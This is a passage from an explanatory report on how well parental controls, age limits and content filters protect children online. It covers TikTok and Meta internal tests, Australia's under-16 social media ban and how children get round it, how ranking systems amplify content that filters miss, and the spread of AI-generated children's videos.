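TikTok tested its improved screen-time tools in this way. According to a state's complaint cited by KGI, TikTok's head of research and development was willing before the test to "accept a 5% drop in stay time" among groups such as minors and excessive users. That was the largest drop the company would accept, so it doesn't measure the tools' effect. The estimate from the test was that the tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes a day on weekdays and 15 at weekends.

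Ten minutes would be 5% of a teenager's daily use only if the teenager spent 200 minutes a day on TikTok. In another internal analysis, users TikTok believed to be under 15 averaged 1.74 hours a day, or about 104 minutes. On that basis, the weekday reduction was nearly 10%, twice the ceiling, though this is only a rough guide because the analysis is undated. TikTok asked in an internal document whether the effect was "acceptable", and Christakis finds it unclear whether that meant large enough or small enough.

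The 10 minutes also cannot be an average over all minors if the tools remained optional, because with 1.5% of minors using them, each user would have had to cut more than 11 hours a day. The estimate must describe either the people who used the tools or a version that reached most minors. TikTok could also measure only time on its own app, so it couldn't tell whether the 14-year-old spent the 10 minutes asleep, which was probably a gain, or on YouTube, which may have changed nothing.

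Academic research has fewer large experiments. *Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?* (Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone, 2023) searched 1,656 articles and reviewed 40 studies in detail. It found that families' use of controls depended on the ages of parents and children, their digital skills, how involved the parents were and how much they wanted to reduce risk. This is further evidence that families who use controls aren't a random sample.

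Christakis summarizes the same review as showing that parental controls have minimal to no effect. The 40 studies that Stoilova and colleagues list can't support a claim that strong, because many are interviews, design workshops or analyses of app reviews. Such studies can explain why a control fails but can't measure its average effect.

One of the 40 is a randomized experiment in Chile by the economists Gallego, Malamud and Pop-Eleches (2020). They texted some parents about how much their children had been using the internet, and helped some install parental control software. Children's internet use was 6% to 10% lower when parents received the information. Help with the software had no clear effect. Parents who know how much their children use the internet may be able to limit it without an app. The study measured total use on home laptops, so its findings may not apply to a teenager's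 phone.

The results on filters are also discouraging. Przybylski and Nash (2018) compared European teenagers in homes with and without internet filters. Filter use explained less than 0.5% of the variation in whether teenagers had recently seen sexual material online. Parents choose whether to use filters, so this comparison has the same weakness as MYST. More hopefully, a one-year study by Miltuze, Sebre and Martinsone (2020) linked consistent, appropriate parental restrictions to less compulsive internet use, though rules that change with a parent's mood may do much less.

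All of this research concerns time, filters or monitoring. The closest experimental evidence on recommendations is Mosseri's account of Instagram's tests of a default Following feed, but he was describing users in general, not supervised teenagers. There seems to be no published trial in which researchers offered randomly chosen families stricter recommendation settings and then asked how the children were doing.

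Meta could run a randomized trial fairly easily. It could invite a random half of parents to set the Following feed as the default, then compare all the teenagers in the two halves. The comparison would need to include teenagers whose parents ignored the invitation, because families that accept may differ from the rest in other ways. Suppose 20% of invited parents accepted, and the share of teenagers reporting upsetting recommendations was one percentage point lower in the invited half than in the other. If the invitation changed nothing else, the setting would have lowered the share by about five points in the families that accepted it.

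### How children feel about being supervised

Even an effective control has a downside if it damages trust. Parent Zone reports that several studies found that parental controls had either neutral effects, because children got round them, or negative effects, because they led to family conflict.

Ghosh and colleagues (2018), whose study Stoilova and colleagues also reviewed, analyzed 736 reviews of parental control apps that children and teenagers had posted on Google's app store. About three quarters gave the app one star. The reviewers complained that the apps were too restrictive and invaded their privacy, and some said the apps had hurt their relationship with their parents. Angry users are more likely than contented ones to write reviews, so the proportion is a poor guide to what children in general think, but the complaints are still informative. Parents noticed them too. One is quoted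 in the title of another study as saying "The kids hate it, but we love it!" about a device for managing a family's internet.

In FOSI's 2026 survey, between 81% and 86% of parents and children, depending on the control, said controls worked when families used them. These figures may be high partly because families who found a control useless had probably turned it off.

Teenagers do not always want looser limits. According to internal research that Christakis quotes, TikTok users asked for "restrictive solutions" because tools they could ignore were useless. Balkam (2025) told the US Senate that teenagers highly value features that let them block, mute, report or stay private. These requests are compatible, since a 14-year-old may want the app to stop at 10 p.m. and still object to a parent reading a list of everyone they talked to.

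Many families have conflict over phones without any parental control software. In a US survey by Pew Research Center (2024), half of parents said they had looked through their teenager's phone, and about four in ten parents and teenagers said they regularly argued about phone use. A time limit that both sides have agreed on could reduce this conflict, but a secret monitoring app could make it much worse if the teenager found it.

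Parents can check on their children without seeing everything they do. Some check in through a game or a messaging app, which the Digital Wellness Lab describes as less intrusive than calls or texts. In October 2026, Meta began letting parents see the topics a teenager had asked its AI app about, but not the conversations, according to *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026). Topics can still reveal a lot, and a teenager may stop asking about private matters once a parent can see the topic.

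That risk matters because nine in ten children told FOSI that they could talk to their parents if something online made them feel unsafe. A parent who discovers a worrying topic through a report and reacts badly may lose some of the child's trust.

Parents can adjust a teenager's recommendations without learning what the teenager watches, for example by turning off autoplay, choosing a stricter content setting or making friends' posts the opening feed. But Instagram bundles these controls with letting parents see the teenager's list of contacts, so a 14-year-old who would accept these changes may refuse supervision altogether.

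## How do children get round the limits?

A child evades a limit by stopping it from applying while they keep using the service. This goes further than turning down supervision, which Instagram allows a 14-year-old to do. The effect on recommendations depends on which part of the system fails.

| Part that fails | Typical case | Effect on recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Age record | The account has a false birthday, or the child uses an adult's profile | The system treats the child as older, often as an adult |
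| Link to a parent | The child opens a second account that the parent doesn't know about | The parent's settings apply only to the first account |
| Device | The child uses another device, a private browser or a tool that hides their location | Settings tied to the first device or the child's country don't apply |
| Content filter | The child words a search so that a block misses it | One block fails and the others stay on |
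| Choice of service | The child moves to another app or site | The new service's rules apply, if it has any |

A child can get round an age limit without knowing it exists, as when a 6-year-old watches cartoons on a parent's YouTube profile. There are few figures on borrowed profiles or reworded searches, so the best evidence concerns false ages and extra accounts.

### How a small lie leads to an adult's feed

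Until recently, children could usually get round age limits by entering a false date of birth. BBC News' *'It's so easy to lie'* describes how reporters opened accounts on several major platforms in 2024 by entering an age over 18, and none of the platforms asked for proof.

In an online YouGov survey for Ofcom in August 2024, 22% of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had one that gave their age as 18 or over, Biometric Update reports. A 2022 survey for Ofcom found 32%, but a different company ran it, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Ofcom cancelled the next survey because its method was no longer feasible, according to the official notice for *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5*. There will therefore be no directly comparable figure for the period since UK age checks became stricter in July 2025.

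Many of these children probably weren't trying to get an adult's feed. A 14-year-old who joined Instagram at 9 and claimed to be 13, the minimum age, would now be listed as 18, because the recorded age rises each year with the real one.

A teenager whom Meta has recorded as an adult loses nearly every protection at once. Meta's 13+ content setting, two-hour limit and night block, and its new feed choices for American teenagers, all depend on the recorded age. The teenager's feed can also include posts that Meta withholds from minors. A teenager who gets one blocked search past a filter still has a teenager's feed.

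The protections a child loses also depend on how much they overstate their age. A 14-year-old whose account says 16 still gets most of Instagram's teenage settings, but one whose account says 18 gets none.

### What happened to accounts in Australia

Australia's minimum age gives children a stronger reason to lie about their age, because a 14-year-old who tells the truth now loses their account. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) has the most detailed results so far. The regulator surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15, and their parents, shortly before the limit took effect in December 2025 and again about three months later.

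After the limit took effect, the share of children with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. About seven in ten of those who had an account before the limit still had one. Of all the children, 13% had lost or given up every account, but about three quarters of that group kept using the platforms without one. Overall use fell only slightly, from 85.9% to 81.5%.

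Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. That figure may seem far higher than the survey's because one child can have several accounts, and some accounts may have been long abandoned.

eSafety asked the 357 children who still had accounts how they had kept them. They could give more than one reason.

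| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The platform hadn't asked them to verify their age | 50.2% |
| The account gave an age of 16 or over | 37.1% |
| An age check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They got past the limit in another way, such as with someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped them get past it | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN, which can hide a user's location | 7.4% |
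| A parent reported the account but the platform left it open | 4.1% |
| They appealed and got the account back | 2.5% |

The most common reason, which applied to half of these children, is that they simply carried on as before without evading anything. Children may prefer to blame the platform, and eSafety, which enforces the law, has some reason to do so too. But other evidence supports this. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) describes a commercial survey in which only 31% of children had ever been through a face check, and close to half of those said they could pass as over 16.

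About 30 children in eSafety's survey said they had opened a new account after a platform deactivated their old one. That is a fairly small share of all the children surveyed, but only about 156 of the earlier account holders said they'd had an account shut down. This suggests that roughly one in five children who lost an account opened a new one within three months. The estimate is rough because the two questions went to slightly different groups.

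An independent study, *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), found more evasion. It surveyed 408 people aged 12 to 16 before the limit took effect and about three months after. More than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms. Between 15% and 19% reported using a "fake" account, and 6% to 11% reported using a private browser. A "fake" account could be a second account or a child's only one, so the 15% to 19% range isn't an exact measure of second accounts.

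In the study, daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. The researchers found no clear difference between people just below the age limit and people just above it. But they had chosen their sample size to detect a gap of 45 percentage points, so they could easily have missed one of 10 or 15. The study therefore doesn't show that the law did nothing, though some have read it that way.

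Evidence that children still have accounts isn't enough to show that a company broke the law. The regulator has to prove that the platform failed to take reasonable steps, as eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* explains. In July 2026 the regulator still had concerns about all five platforms it had named in March, according to FBC News. By October it was preparing a case against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Social media ban*.

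### When a parent helps

In eSafety's survey, parents helped 10.9% of account holders, or about 5% of all the children surveyed. Other parents tried to enforce the limit by reporting the account, without result. About three children said this had happened for every eight who said a parent had helped them stay.

Parents who help their children get round the limits do not break the law, because Australia penalizes only the companies. A parent who has watched a 15-year-old use Instagram sensibly for a year may reasonably think that the family should decide. Where access is concerned, such help looks more like a household rule conflicting with a public one than like evasion.

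However, a false birthday affects more than access. The parent means to let a 14-year-old have an account, but the ranking system receives only an age. If that age is 18, the parent has also removed the content filter and the time limit, perhaps without realizing it. Removing those limits does count as evasion, and the parent may have wanted to keep them.

Under a consent rule like California's, a parent can approve a personalized feed while the account keeps the child's real age. Australia has no such exemption, so a parent who wants to give permission can do so only by lying about the child's age.

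The best argument against an exemption is that one family's exception affects other families. In eSafety's survey, the share of parents who felt pressure to conform to what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% before the limit to 17.3% three months later. The share of children who said that most kids their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%. Some teachers also reported that students seemed relieved to be off social media, according to eSafety (2026). If exceptions became common, that pressure could return. This is a decent reason to refuse an exemption, but refusing can harm children whose parents will help them get round the limit anyway, because a false age can leave them with weaker protections than their real age would.

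### Catching evasion means watching more people

Some countermeasures apply only during the age check. A service can limit the number of attempts, or use liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. Neither requires a lasting record of what people do on the service.

eSafety found that platforms were letting children repeat the same age check until they passed, according to JURIST's *Australia online regulator reports non-compliance with social media ban* (2026). In Australia's technology trial, 59% of 14-year-olds passed as 16 on one attempt. If each attempt were independent, 93% would pass within three. The true figure would be lower, because a face that looks young in one picture tends to look young in the next. Still, even a good check becomes much weaker if children can keep trying.

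Other countermeasures continue after sign-up. The Meta consent judgment requires Meta to look for adult accounts whose activity resembles a teenager's. This could catch a 14-year-old registered as 18, but it means monitoring every adult account.

Many of the people Meta flags will be adults. Suppose a service has 1.8 million adult users and, as in the earlier example, the 13,000 minors with adult accounts that the judgment's first-year ceilings for commercial methods would allow. If the software flags 80% of those minors and 2% of the adults, it will flag 10,400 minors and 36,000 adults. Adults would make up more than three quarters of the people who have to take another check or accept teenage settings. A cautious company could flag fewer adults, but it would miss more children.

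Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, objects that the settlement "will subject all users to invasive age assurance", EdSource reports. The loss of privacy would be easier to justify if behavioral monitoring worked well. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) expresses serious doubts about some of these systems and warns that they may have missed large numbers of children.

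The judgment requires Meta to tell a supervising parent when it suspects that a teenager has a second account. Meta presumably has to compare accounts for signs of a common owner, such as a shared device. In a household with one tablet, a sibling's account could look like the teenager's second one.

Notifying a parent about a teenager's second account can do harm even when the notice is correct. The teenager may have the account to avoid a time limit, or to ask about their sexuality where relatives won't see it, and the parent gets a notice in both cases. A narrower rule could apply teenage settings to both accounts and count time on either toward the same limit, without telling anyone that the second account exists. The teenager could then no longer use the second account to get round the limits, but would keep some privacy.

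The notice also can't reach parents who haven't linked an account, and very few had done so by early 2025. When reviewing the settlement, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers raised concerns about ways round the parental controls and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't monitor them, according to Daily Journal. But she approved it rather than prolong the case "for a tweak".

### Where children go instead

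A strict limit is most likely to push children elsewhere when a similar service is easy to find, as is the case with pornography. Ofcom reports that since UK law began requiring age checks, many pornography sites that comply have lost a lot of traffic, while some without checks have gained traffic. Almost half of the pornography services that children visit have no checks.

These findings don't show how many children moved. Adults who dislike showing identification may account for much of the traffic. Ofcom also found that checks seem to put off many children who try to get in, and it considers reported circumvention low, though children may be reluctant to admit it.

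Social apps are harder to replace, because a teenager's friends have to move too. In eSafety's survey, the share of children using Pinterest rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and the share using BeReal, a photo-sharing app, rose from 0.2% to 2.2%. Neither was on eSafety's list of restricted platforms, but the share using Reddit, which was, also rose, from 6.1% to 9.4%. The survey had no comparison group, and the children were a few months older the second time, so some of these increases might have happened without the law.

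The share of children using messaging services at least daily also rose, from 40.5% to 52.3%. Messages from friends carry their own risks, but a conversation usually has no ranking system choosing what comes next. A child who spends an hour in a group chat instead of on TikTok may therefore be better protected from the risks of recommendations. The same may be true of a child who moves from YouTube to YouTube Kids. AdNews reports such a move, but eSafety found almost no change in the use of YouTube Kids.

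The largest shift may have been to the same platforms without an account. Subtracting the children with their own account from all those who used each platform gives these shares of the 803 children:

| Platform | Used it without their own account, before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 44.8% | 50.3% |
| TikTok | 7.6% | 12.9% |
| Instagram | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| Snapchat | 2.9% | 4.6% |

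The figures include a few children who weren't sure whether they had an account. The rest either watched signed out or used someone else's profile, so limits tied to their own account didn't apply. Children were doing both on family televisions long before Australia changed its law.

Parents also seem to have lost track of some of this use. Among children who had recently used social media, the share whose parents didn't know rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. The increase appeared only for girls and for 10- to 12-year-olds. Some parents may have known but not wanted to say so once the age limit was in force. Parents' awareness of their children's messaging, gaming and chatbot use didn't change, which makes it more likely that the limit contributed to the increase.

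## How do ranking systems, creators and companies get round the limits?

A 14-year-old who enters a false birthday is trying to get past a limit, but limits can also fail without anyone trying to beat them, when an optimizer is seeking attention. An optimizer is anything that searches for the highest score on some measure. Ranking algorithms optimize for engagement, video makers for views and product teams for growth in use. Each tends to find ways to raise its score that the limit doesn't exclude. Some of the evidence for this comes from deployed systems, some from simulations and some only from theory.

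### How a ranking finds a filter's mistakes

Suppose a service has 10,000 videos, of which 1,000 are unsuitable for children. A filter removes 95% of the unsuitable ones and none of the others. Of the 9,050 videos left, 50 (0.55%) are unsuitable. If the service filled each child's feed with 100 of these videos chosen at random, there would be about one unsuitable video for every two feeds.

The service doesn't choose at random, though. It ranks by predicted engagement. Suppose an unsuitable video is five times as likely as a suitable one to reach the top 100. If *p* is the chance for a suitable video, then

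9,000 × *p* + 50 × 5*p* = 100

This makes *p* about 1.1%. On average, about 2.7 of the top 100 videos are unsuitable, almost five times their share of the videos that passed the filter. The table shows how the number of unsuitable videos in the top 100 changes with a better filter or a stronger link between unsuitability and engagement.

| Chance of reaching the top 100, compared with a suitable video | Unsuitable videos in the top 100, 95% filter | Unsuitable videos in the top 100, 99% filter |
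|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| 5 times as high | 2.7 | 0.55 |
| 20 times as high | 10 | 2.2 |

Improving the filter so that it catches 99% of unsuitable material instead of 95% would cut the share it misses from 5% to 1%. But if the ranking system showed the missed material five times as often as an unranked feed would, the child would see as much of it as with the weaker filter and no ranking.

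A filter removes only the unsuitable videos it can recognize. Ranking the rest by engagement then favors the unsuitable videos it missed, because they also tend to be engaging. The same thing happens when engineers subtract a penalty for risk, because the classifier's mistakes matter most for the most engaging videos.

This is also a case of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control, an idea often summarised as "a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target". Passing the filter is good evidence that a typical video is suitable, but weaker evidence for a video in the top 100. Of all the videos that pass, 99.45% are suitable, compared with 97.3% of the top 100, because the ranking chose those videos for a different reason.

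The arithmetic is theoretical, and the factor of five is an assumption. The true factor could even be below one. In *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied two Chinese video apps and found that videos harmful to teenagers received fewer likes than harmless ones. A ranking based only on likes might therefore rank such videos lower. But most rankings also count watch time, and people can watch a video to the end without liking it. A platform could measure the factor by having reviewers check one sample of everything that passed its filter and another of what it recommended to children.

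### Just inside the line

Even a filter that makes no errors affects which videos do best. Mark Zuckerberg (2018) wrote in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* that Facebook's researchers had found that people engage more, on average, with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. He called such posts borderline content. The finding comes from a deployed system, but it is about Facebook's users in general rather than children specifically.

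According to Zuckerberg, the pattern appeared wherever the company drew the line, so a stricter rule wouldn't remove it. In the earlier example, a platform scores videos from 0 to 10 for their focus on weight and appearance and withholds anything above 6 from teenagers. If the pattern holds, videos scoring 5.9 will do best, or those scoring 3.9 if the platform lowers the limit to 4. The stricter limit still helps because the videos are milder.

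Facebook responded by showing a post to fewer people the closer it came to breaking the rules, a change Packt Hub reported at the time. If the reduction is large enough, creators no longer gain by approaching the limit. This requires software that can judge how close a post is to breaking the rules, which is harder than judging whether it breaks them.

Five years later, Instagram was still showing vulnerable teenagers plenty of questionable content that its rules allowed. Reuters' *Instagram shows more 'eating disorder adjacent' content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes internal Meta research in which teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies saw about three times as many "eating disorder adjacent" posts as other teenagers did. 段, summarizing the research in Chinese, adds that there were 223 teenagers in this group. Mature themes, risky behavior, and violence and suffering together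 made up 27% of what they saw, almost twice the share for other teenagers.

This difference was also observed in a deployed system, but the ranking may not have caused it. Meta's researchers warned that some of the teenagers might have looked for the material. A Meta spokesperson said the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences.

A ranking system can also learn from signals that a limit doesn't cover. When Zhou and colleagues' test accounts viewed the comments under harmful videos, harmful recommendations rose by 50% within 24 hours. TikTok also showed a minor's account suggested searches about self-harm, through a feature next to the feed. In theory, a ranking system could also get round a ban on a particular signal by using others that correlate with it. If it couldn't use a teenager's interest in dieting, it might still use the songs, creators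 and late hours that go with that interest.

### When the system changes the user

A system that plans for months of use can also raise engagement by changing what the child likes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. For example, a service may have more videos for one interest than another, and an enthusiast may watch more than a casual viewer. A recommender that learns by trial and error what raises long-run engagement can end up steering users toward the tastes that are easier to satisfy, even if nobody designed it to.

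Suppose each drawing video earns 5 points of engagement from the 14-year-old, and each prank video earns 4. Over 100 videos, drawing would earn 500 points. But if the teenager liked pranks more after 20 prank videos, so that each later one earned 7 points, 100 prank videos would earn 640 (20 at 4 points and 80 at 7). A system that maximizes engagement with only the next video would choose drawing every time, while one that maximizes the total over 100 videos would choose pranks. All the prank videos could be within the teenager's content setting.

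Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users whose preferences changed according to a model from earlier research. The system that maximized long-run engagement drove the users' preferences toward a single point. A system that maximized only immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree, so restricting a system to immediate engagement does not fully prevent the effect.

The paper also proposes a penalty for engagement that exists only because the recommender shifted the user's preferences, compared with an estimate of how they would have changed under random recommendations. If the 14-year-old would otherwise have gone on valuing pranks at 4 points, the shift accounts for 3 points on each of the last 80 videos, or 240 in total. Subtracting those leaves 400 points for pranks against 500 for drawing, so the system stays with drawing. On the paper's measure, the long-run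 system did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a system trained with the penalty.

Companies including YouTube and Meta have used this kind of long-run training in real services. However, Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence occurs in practice. The incentive follows from theory and the effect appears in simulation, but this does not show that Instagram has changed anyone's tastes.

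The penalty would also be awkward to apply to children. If a recommendation gets a 6-year-old interested in dinosaurs, and random videos might not have, the penalty would apply just as it would if the child had become interested in pranks.

### Videos made to look child-friendly

Video makers can study how a platform ranks and filters videos, then adapt to both. The best-known early case is the 2017 wave of disturbing cartoons often called Elsagate, after the Disney character Elsa. Papadamou and colleagues found that the videos' titles, tags and thumbnails closely resembled those of ordinary children's programs. In the part of their hand-labeled sample that came from searches and channels associated with the scandal, 79% of the videos with "Peppa" in the title were disturbing, as were 63% of those with "Elsa".

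These percentages don't apply to Peppa Pig videos in general, because the researchers were looking for disturbing ones. But they show that a familiar name in a title didn't guarantee that a video was suitable for children. Some of the disturbing videos, mostly nursery rhymes and cartoons, were in YouTube's education and music categories, which parents might have thought were the safest.

The researchers' classifier flagged 1.1% of the 233,337 Elsagate-related videos in the full collection as inappropriate for toddlers, and 0.5% of the 154,957 other children's videos. YouTube had removed only about a fifth of the disturbing videos in the hand-labeled sample, and these videos had been online for an average of 942 days.

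All of this was observed in a deployed system, but the makers' intentions are inferred. Someone who copied popular titles without thinking about a filter would have produced much the same pattern.

Zhou and colleagues found clearer signs of deliberate evasion on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, and its rival Kwai. Using test accounts that posed as teenagers, they collected 186,727 videos over six months. A classifier flagged 6.11% of them as potentially harmful to teenagers, including videos that sexualized minors or showed dangerous stunts. About 11% of the harmful videos used innocent-sounding terms for forbidden subjects, and 23% contained added noise that makes automatic detection harder. Up to 96% were still available a month later.

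The true share of harmful videos was probably lower than 6.11%. When the researchers tested the classifier, it wrongly flagged 3.43% of harmless videos and caught about 92% of harmful ones. If 6.11% is the share it flagged, the true figure would be about 3%, and slightly more than half of the flagged videos would be false alarms. A rate of 3% is still high for a teenager who watches 90 videos a day.

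### Ten thousand videos in seven months

Generative AI has made it much cheaper to produce children's videos in bulk. The YouTube channel Jo Jo Funland posted more than 10,000 videos in seven months, or about 50 a day, according to LA School Report. Sesame Street has published about 3,900 in 20 years, which is about as many per year as Jo Jo Funland posted every four days.

Creators can optimize for a ranking system without knowing how it works by producing videos in bulk. At a panel held by Brookings (2026), a US research institute, a speaker described online tutorials that teach people to make money from children's attention. Their advice was to "make them at scale and something will trend". If each video had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming popular, a creator who posted 50 a day would have a 78% chance of at least one success in a month, compared with about 0.4% for a creator who posted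 one a week. Creators can then copy whatever succeeded.

In *How generated AI videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed*, Arijeta Lajka reports on a New York Times review of more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children. Journalists played videos from popular channels such as CoComelon in a private browser, then scrolled through the recommended Shorts for 15 minutes at a time. In one session, more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. That session can't have included more than a few dozen videos, so the figure isn't an estimate for YouTube as a whole.

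Larger counts exist, but they come from Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software, and don't concern children. They measure "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI-generated videos. AI slop made up 104 of the first 500 videos that YouTube showed a new account, according to SlashGear's *Study Shows Nearly A Quarter Of YouTube Videos Fed To New Accounts*. On TikTok, it made up 59% of 10,742 videos, according to Constantin (2026), *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*. Both figures come from new accounts, so they describe what the services show before they have much data about a viewer.

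Many of these videos would pass an age limit. One that shows a horse hatching from an egg during "Old MacDonald" contains no violence, sex or swearing. Critics object that the videos are incoherent and sometimes false, although the channels call themselves educational. Lajka quotes the pediatrician Jenny Radesky, who calls them "just attention capture". One maker, a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan, replied that children's television has relied on visual effects for years. Researchers have rarely studied how short videos affect young children, so the harm to learning is plausible but largely unmeasured.

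A parent can't easily filter them out either. YouTube requires makers to disclose AI-generated material only if viewers could mistake it for something real, so an animated video for toddlers needs no label. When the Times sent YouTube five example channels, the company stopped all of them from earning advertising revenue and from appearing on YouTube Kids. It also removed three realistic AI videos from that app. In April 2026, 200 organizations wrote to YouTube and Google about AI-made children's videos, as Fortune (2026) reports. Checking for such problems takes more than a film-style rating. *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* (2026), a benchmark for software that reviews AI-generated children's videos, uses 26 risk labels.

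Attention can also affect the children on screen. *Auditing Engagement Incentives in the Kidfluencer Ecosystem* (Wei, Yang and Chen, 2026) analyzed 5,051 videos from 79 YouTube channels that feature child performers. Videos with more intensive performance by children tended to get more engagement, but this is only a correlation. The published accuracy scores for the software that looked for signs of exploitation also imply that about a third of the videos it flagged in a test were false alarms. If the link is real, makers have a reason to demand more from the children they film, and age limits for viewers don't prevent that.

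### When a product team is the optimizer

A company can obey a limit and still undo much of its effect. In theory, a team that has to raise use will look for the design that raises it most among those the rule allows. For example, a redesign that increased a 14-year-old's daily use from 60 minutes to 115 would comply with the two-hour limit in the Meta consent judgment.

Instagram weighed benefits to users against lost revenue when it considered an option to hide like counts. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a Harvard discussion paper, traces the option's history through internal documents that the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. In tests, hiding the counts made likes matter less to users, and participants reported benefits for themselves and others. Hiding them also reduced Instagram's revenue by about 1%, with a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points.

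In March 2020, the company's researchers tentatively recommended launching the feature. Instagram launched it 14 months later, switched off by default, which reduced its effect. Meta could say that it offered the tool, while probably losing less revenue than if it had hidden everyone's counts. Instagram explained that some people used like counts to see what was popular, and the tests had also found this drawback to hiding them. The documents show that revenue was part of the discussion, but they can't establish that it decided the outcome.

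According to documents from the American lawsuits that went to trial in 2026, TikTok would let its screen-time tools reduce use by no more than 5%. A teenager at the threshold of the heaviest tenth of users spent 242 minutes a day on the app, so KGI calculates that the tools could remove about 12 minutes. An employee commented that these users see advertisements and that reducing their time could reduce revenue. The 5% cap limited how much a safety feature could cost the company, rather than the risk to users.

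According to the plaintiffs, a technical document at Meta allowed each change to the ranking algorithm to worsen safety by up to 0.24% for teenagers but only 0.1% for users in general. The reason could be innocent, since teenagers are a smaller group with noisier test results, and a team might set a looser limit to avoid rejecting harmless changes by chance. But if 20 changes in a row each used the full allowance, safety would be 4.9% worse for teenagers and 2.0% worse for users in general. According to another internal document, the prevalence of bullying, self-harm and violent material was more than twice as high for teenagers as for the average user.

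The companies respond that they haven't had a full opportunity to present other evidence or their own reading of the data. That caution is fair, because the plaintiffs chose most of the released documents, and some are older than the current safety features. The documents are good evidence that the companies measured these trade-offs, but weaker evidence of how the companies make them today.

### Auditing what reaches children

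Auditors can address selection most directly by checking the feed itself. In the opening example, testing the filter would show that it caught 95% of unsuitable videos, while sampling children's feeds would show that 2.7% of the recommendations were unsuitable.

Companies tend to publish counts of the content they remove. Meta reported removing 6.8 million items from Facebook in early 2025 under its rules on suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, but KGI points out that nobody can tell from that figure whether the rules are working. According to EPIC, the August settlement provides for five years of independent audits of Meta's compliance. An audit that checks only whether the promised settings exist could find Meta compliant even if its recommendations got worse.

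Sampling a feed wouldn't take very much work. To measure a rate of about 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points, reviewers would need to check around 19,000 randomly chosen recommendations, which would take about 160 hours at 30 seconds each. It would be harder to get access to real children's feeds without exposing the children, and to agree on what counts as unsuitable. Papadamou and colleagues' reviewers reached only "moderate" agreement on their four labels.

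Asking families whether a control helps is a poor way to find out whether it works. Stray and colleagues cite research in which placebo controls, which do nothing, made users more satisfied. People can also fail to notice large effects from controls that work.

Once a published rate becomes a target, Goodhart's law applies to it too. A company could train its software on the auditors' past decisions and get very good at removing the videos that auditors recognize. New reviewers and a changed test would make this harder. Outside pressure can still achieve a lot. Zhou and colleagues found that harmful videos became over 75% less common on the Chinese apps after a government crackdown in 2025, though this comparison can't rule out other causes.

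### Using less data

If a ranking system can't use a child's behavior, it can't learn which of the unsuitable videos the filter missed that child will watch. It also loses most of its ability to shift an individual's tastes. EPIC's model law takes this approach by making stated preferences the default.

In the opening example, this would probably reduce the factor of five, but not to one, because a list ranked by overall popularity still favors whatever most people watch. Makers could exploit stated preferences too, since a family that asks for alphabet videos will get the channels that put "alphabet" in their titles. These arguments are theoretical, and the size of the benefit would depend on what the ranking used instead.

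### Approving each video by hand

If a person has watched every video in a catalog, far fewer unsuitable videos are left for a ranking system to recommend. This can be practical for young children because a catalog small enough to review can last them years. One reviewer would need about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work, to watch 20,000 six-minute videos. A 6-year-old who watched 70 a week would need more than five years to finish them.

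YouTube Kids doesn't work this way, and the Times easily found AI-generated videos there.

The method suits older children much less well. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a restricted Youth Mode on Douyin and Kwai blocked every harmful video. But only 30% to 41% of the 683 Chinese teenagers they surveyed used it. The rest didn't, mainly because they thought it was unnecessary or too restrictive.

### Changing the objective

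The last remedy is to rank by something other than engagement. The choice of signals matters a great deal. According to an internal document in the lawsuits, Facebook had given an angry reaction four times the weight of a like when deciding what to show more of, even though Zuckerberg had suggested that people use it for posts they disliked. A company can correct that kind of error by changing one weight.

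Asking viewers what they thought of a video gets closer to what they want. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports that YouTube is testing surveys to identify low-quality AI videos and has shut down 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views. Some people who make their own videos but never appear on camera say the campaign has penalized them too. Any new measure has its own errors, as their complaint illustrates, and creators will adapt to it.

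What people say they want may also conflict with their welfare. Stray and colleagues ask whether a system should refuse a request for dieting videos if it can infer that the user has an eating disorder. A parent could answer the survey for a 6-year-old, but only about the videos the parent had watched.

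## Whose values should prevail?

Before a company can rank by something better than engagement, somebody has to decide what "better" means. Parents, children, the company and the public each have a serious claim to decide. Hard cases show how much say each of them should have.

### The case for parents

Parents know more about their child than any label or viewing log can show, and they have to live with the results. EFF's *Online Privacy for Parents and Youth*, a guide last reviewed in October 2026, leaves decisions about internet use to families because young people's needs differ and change as they grow.

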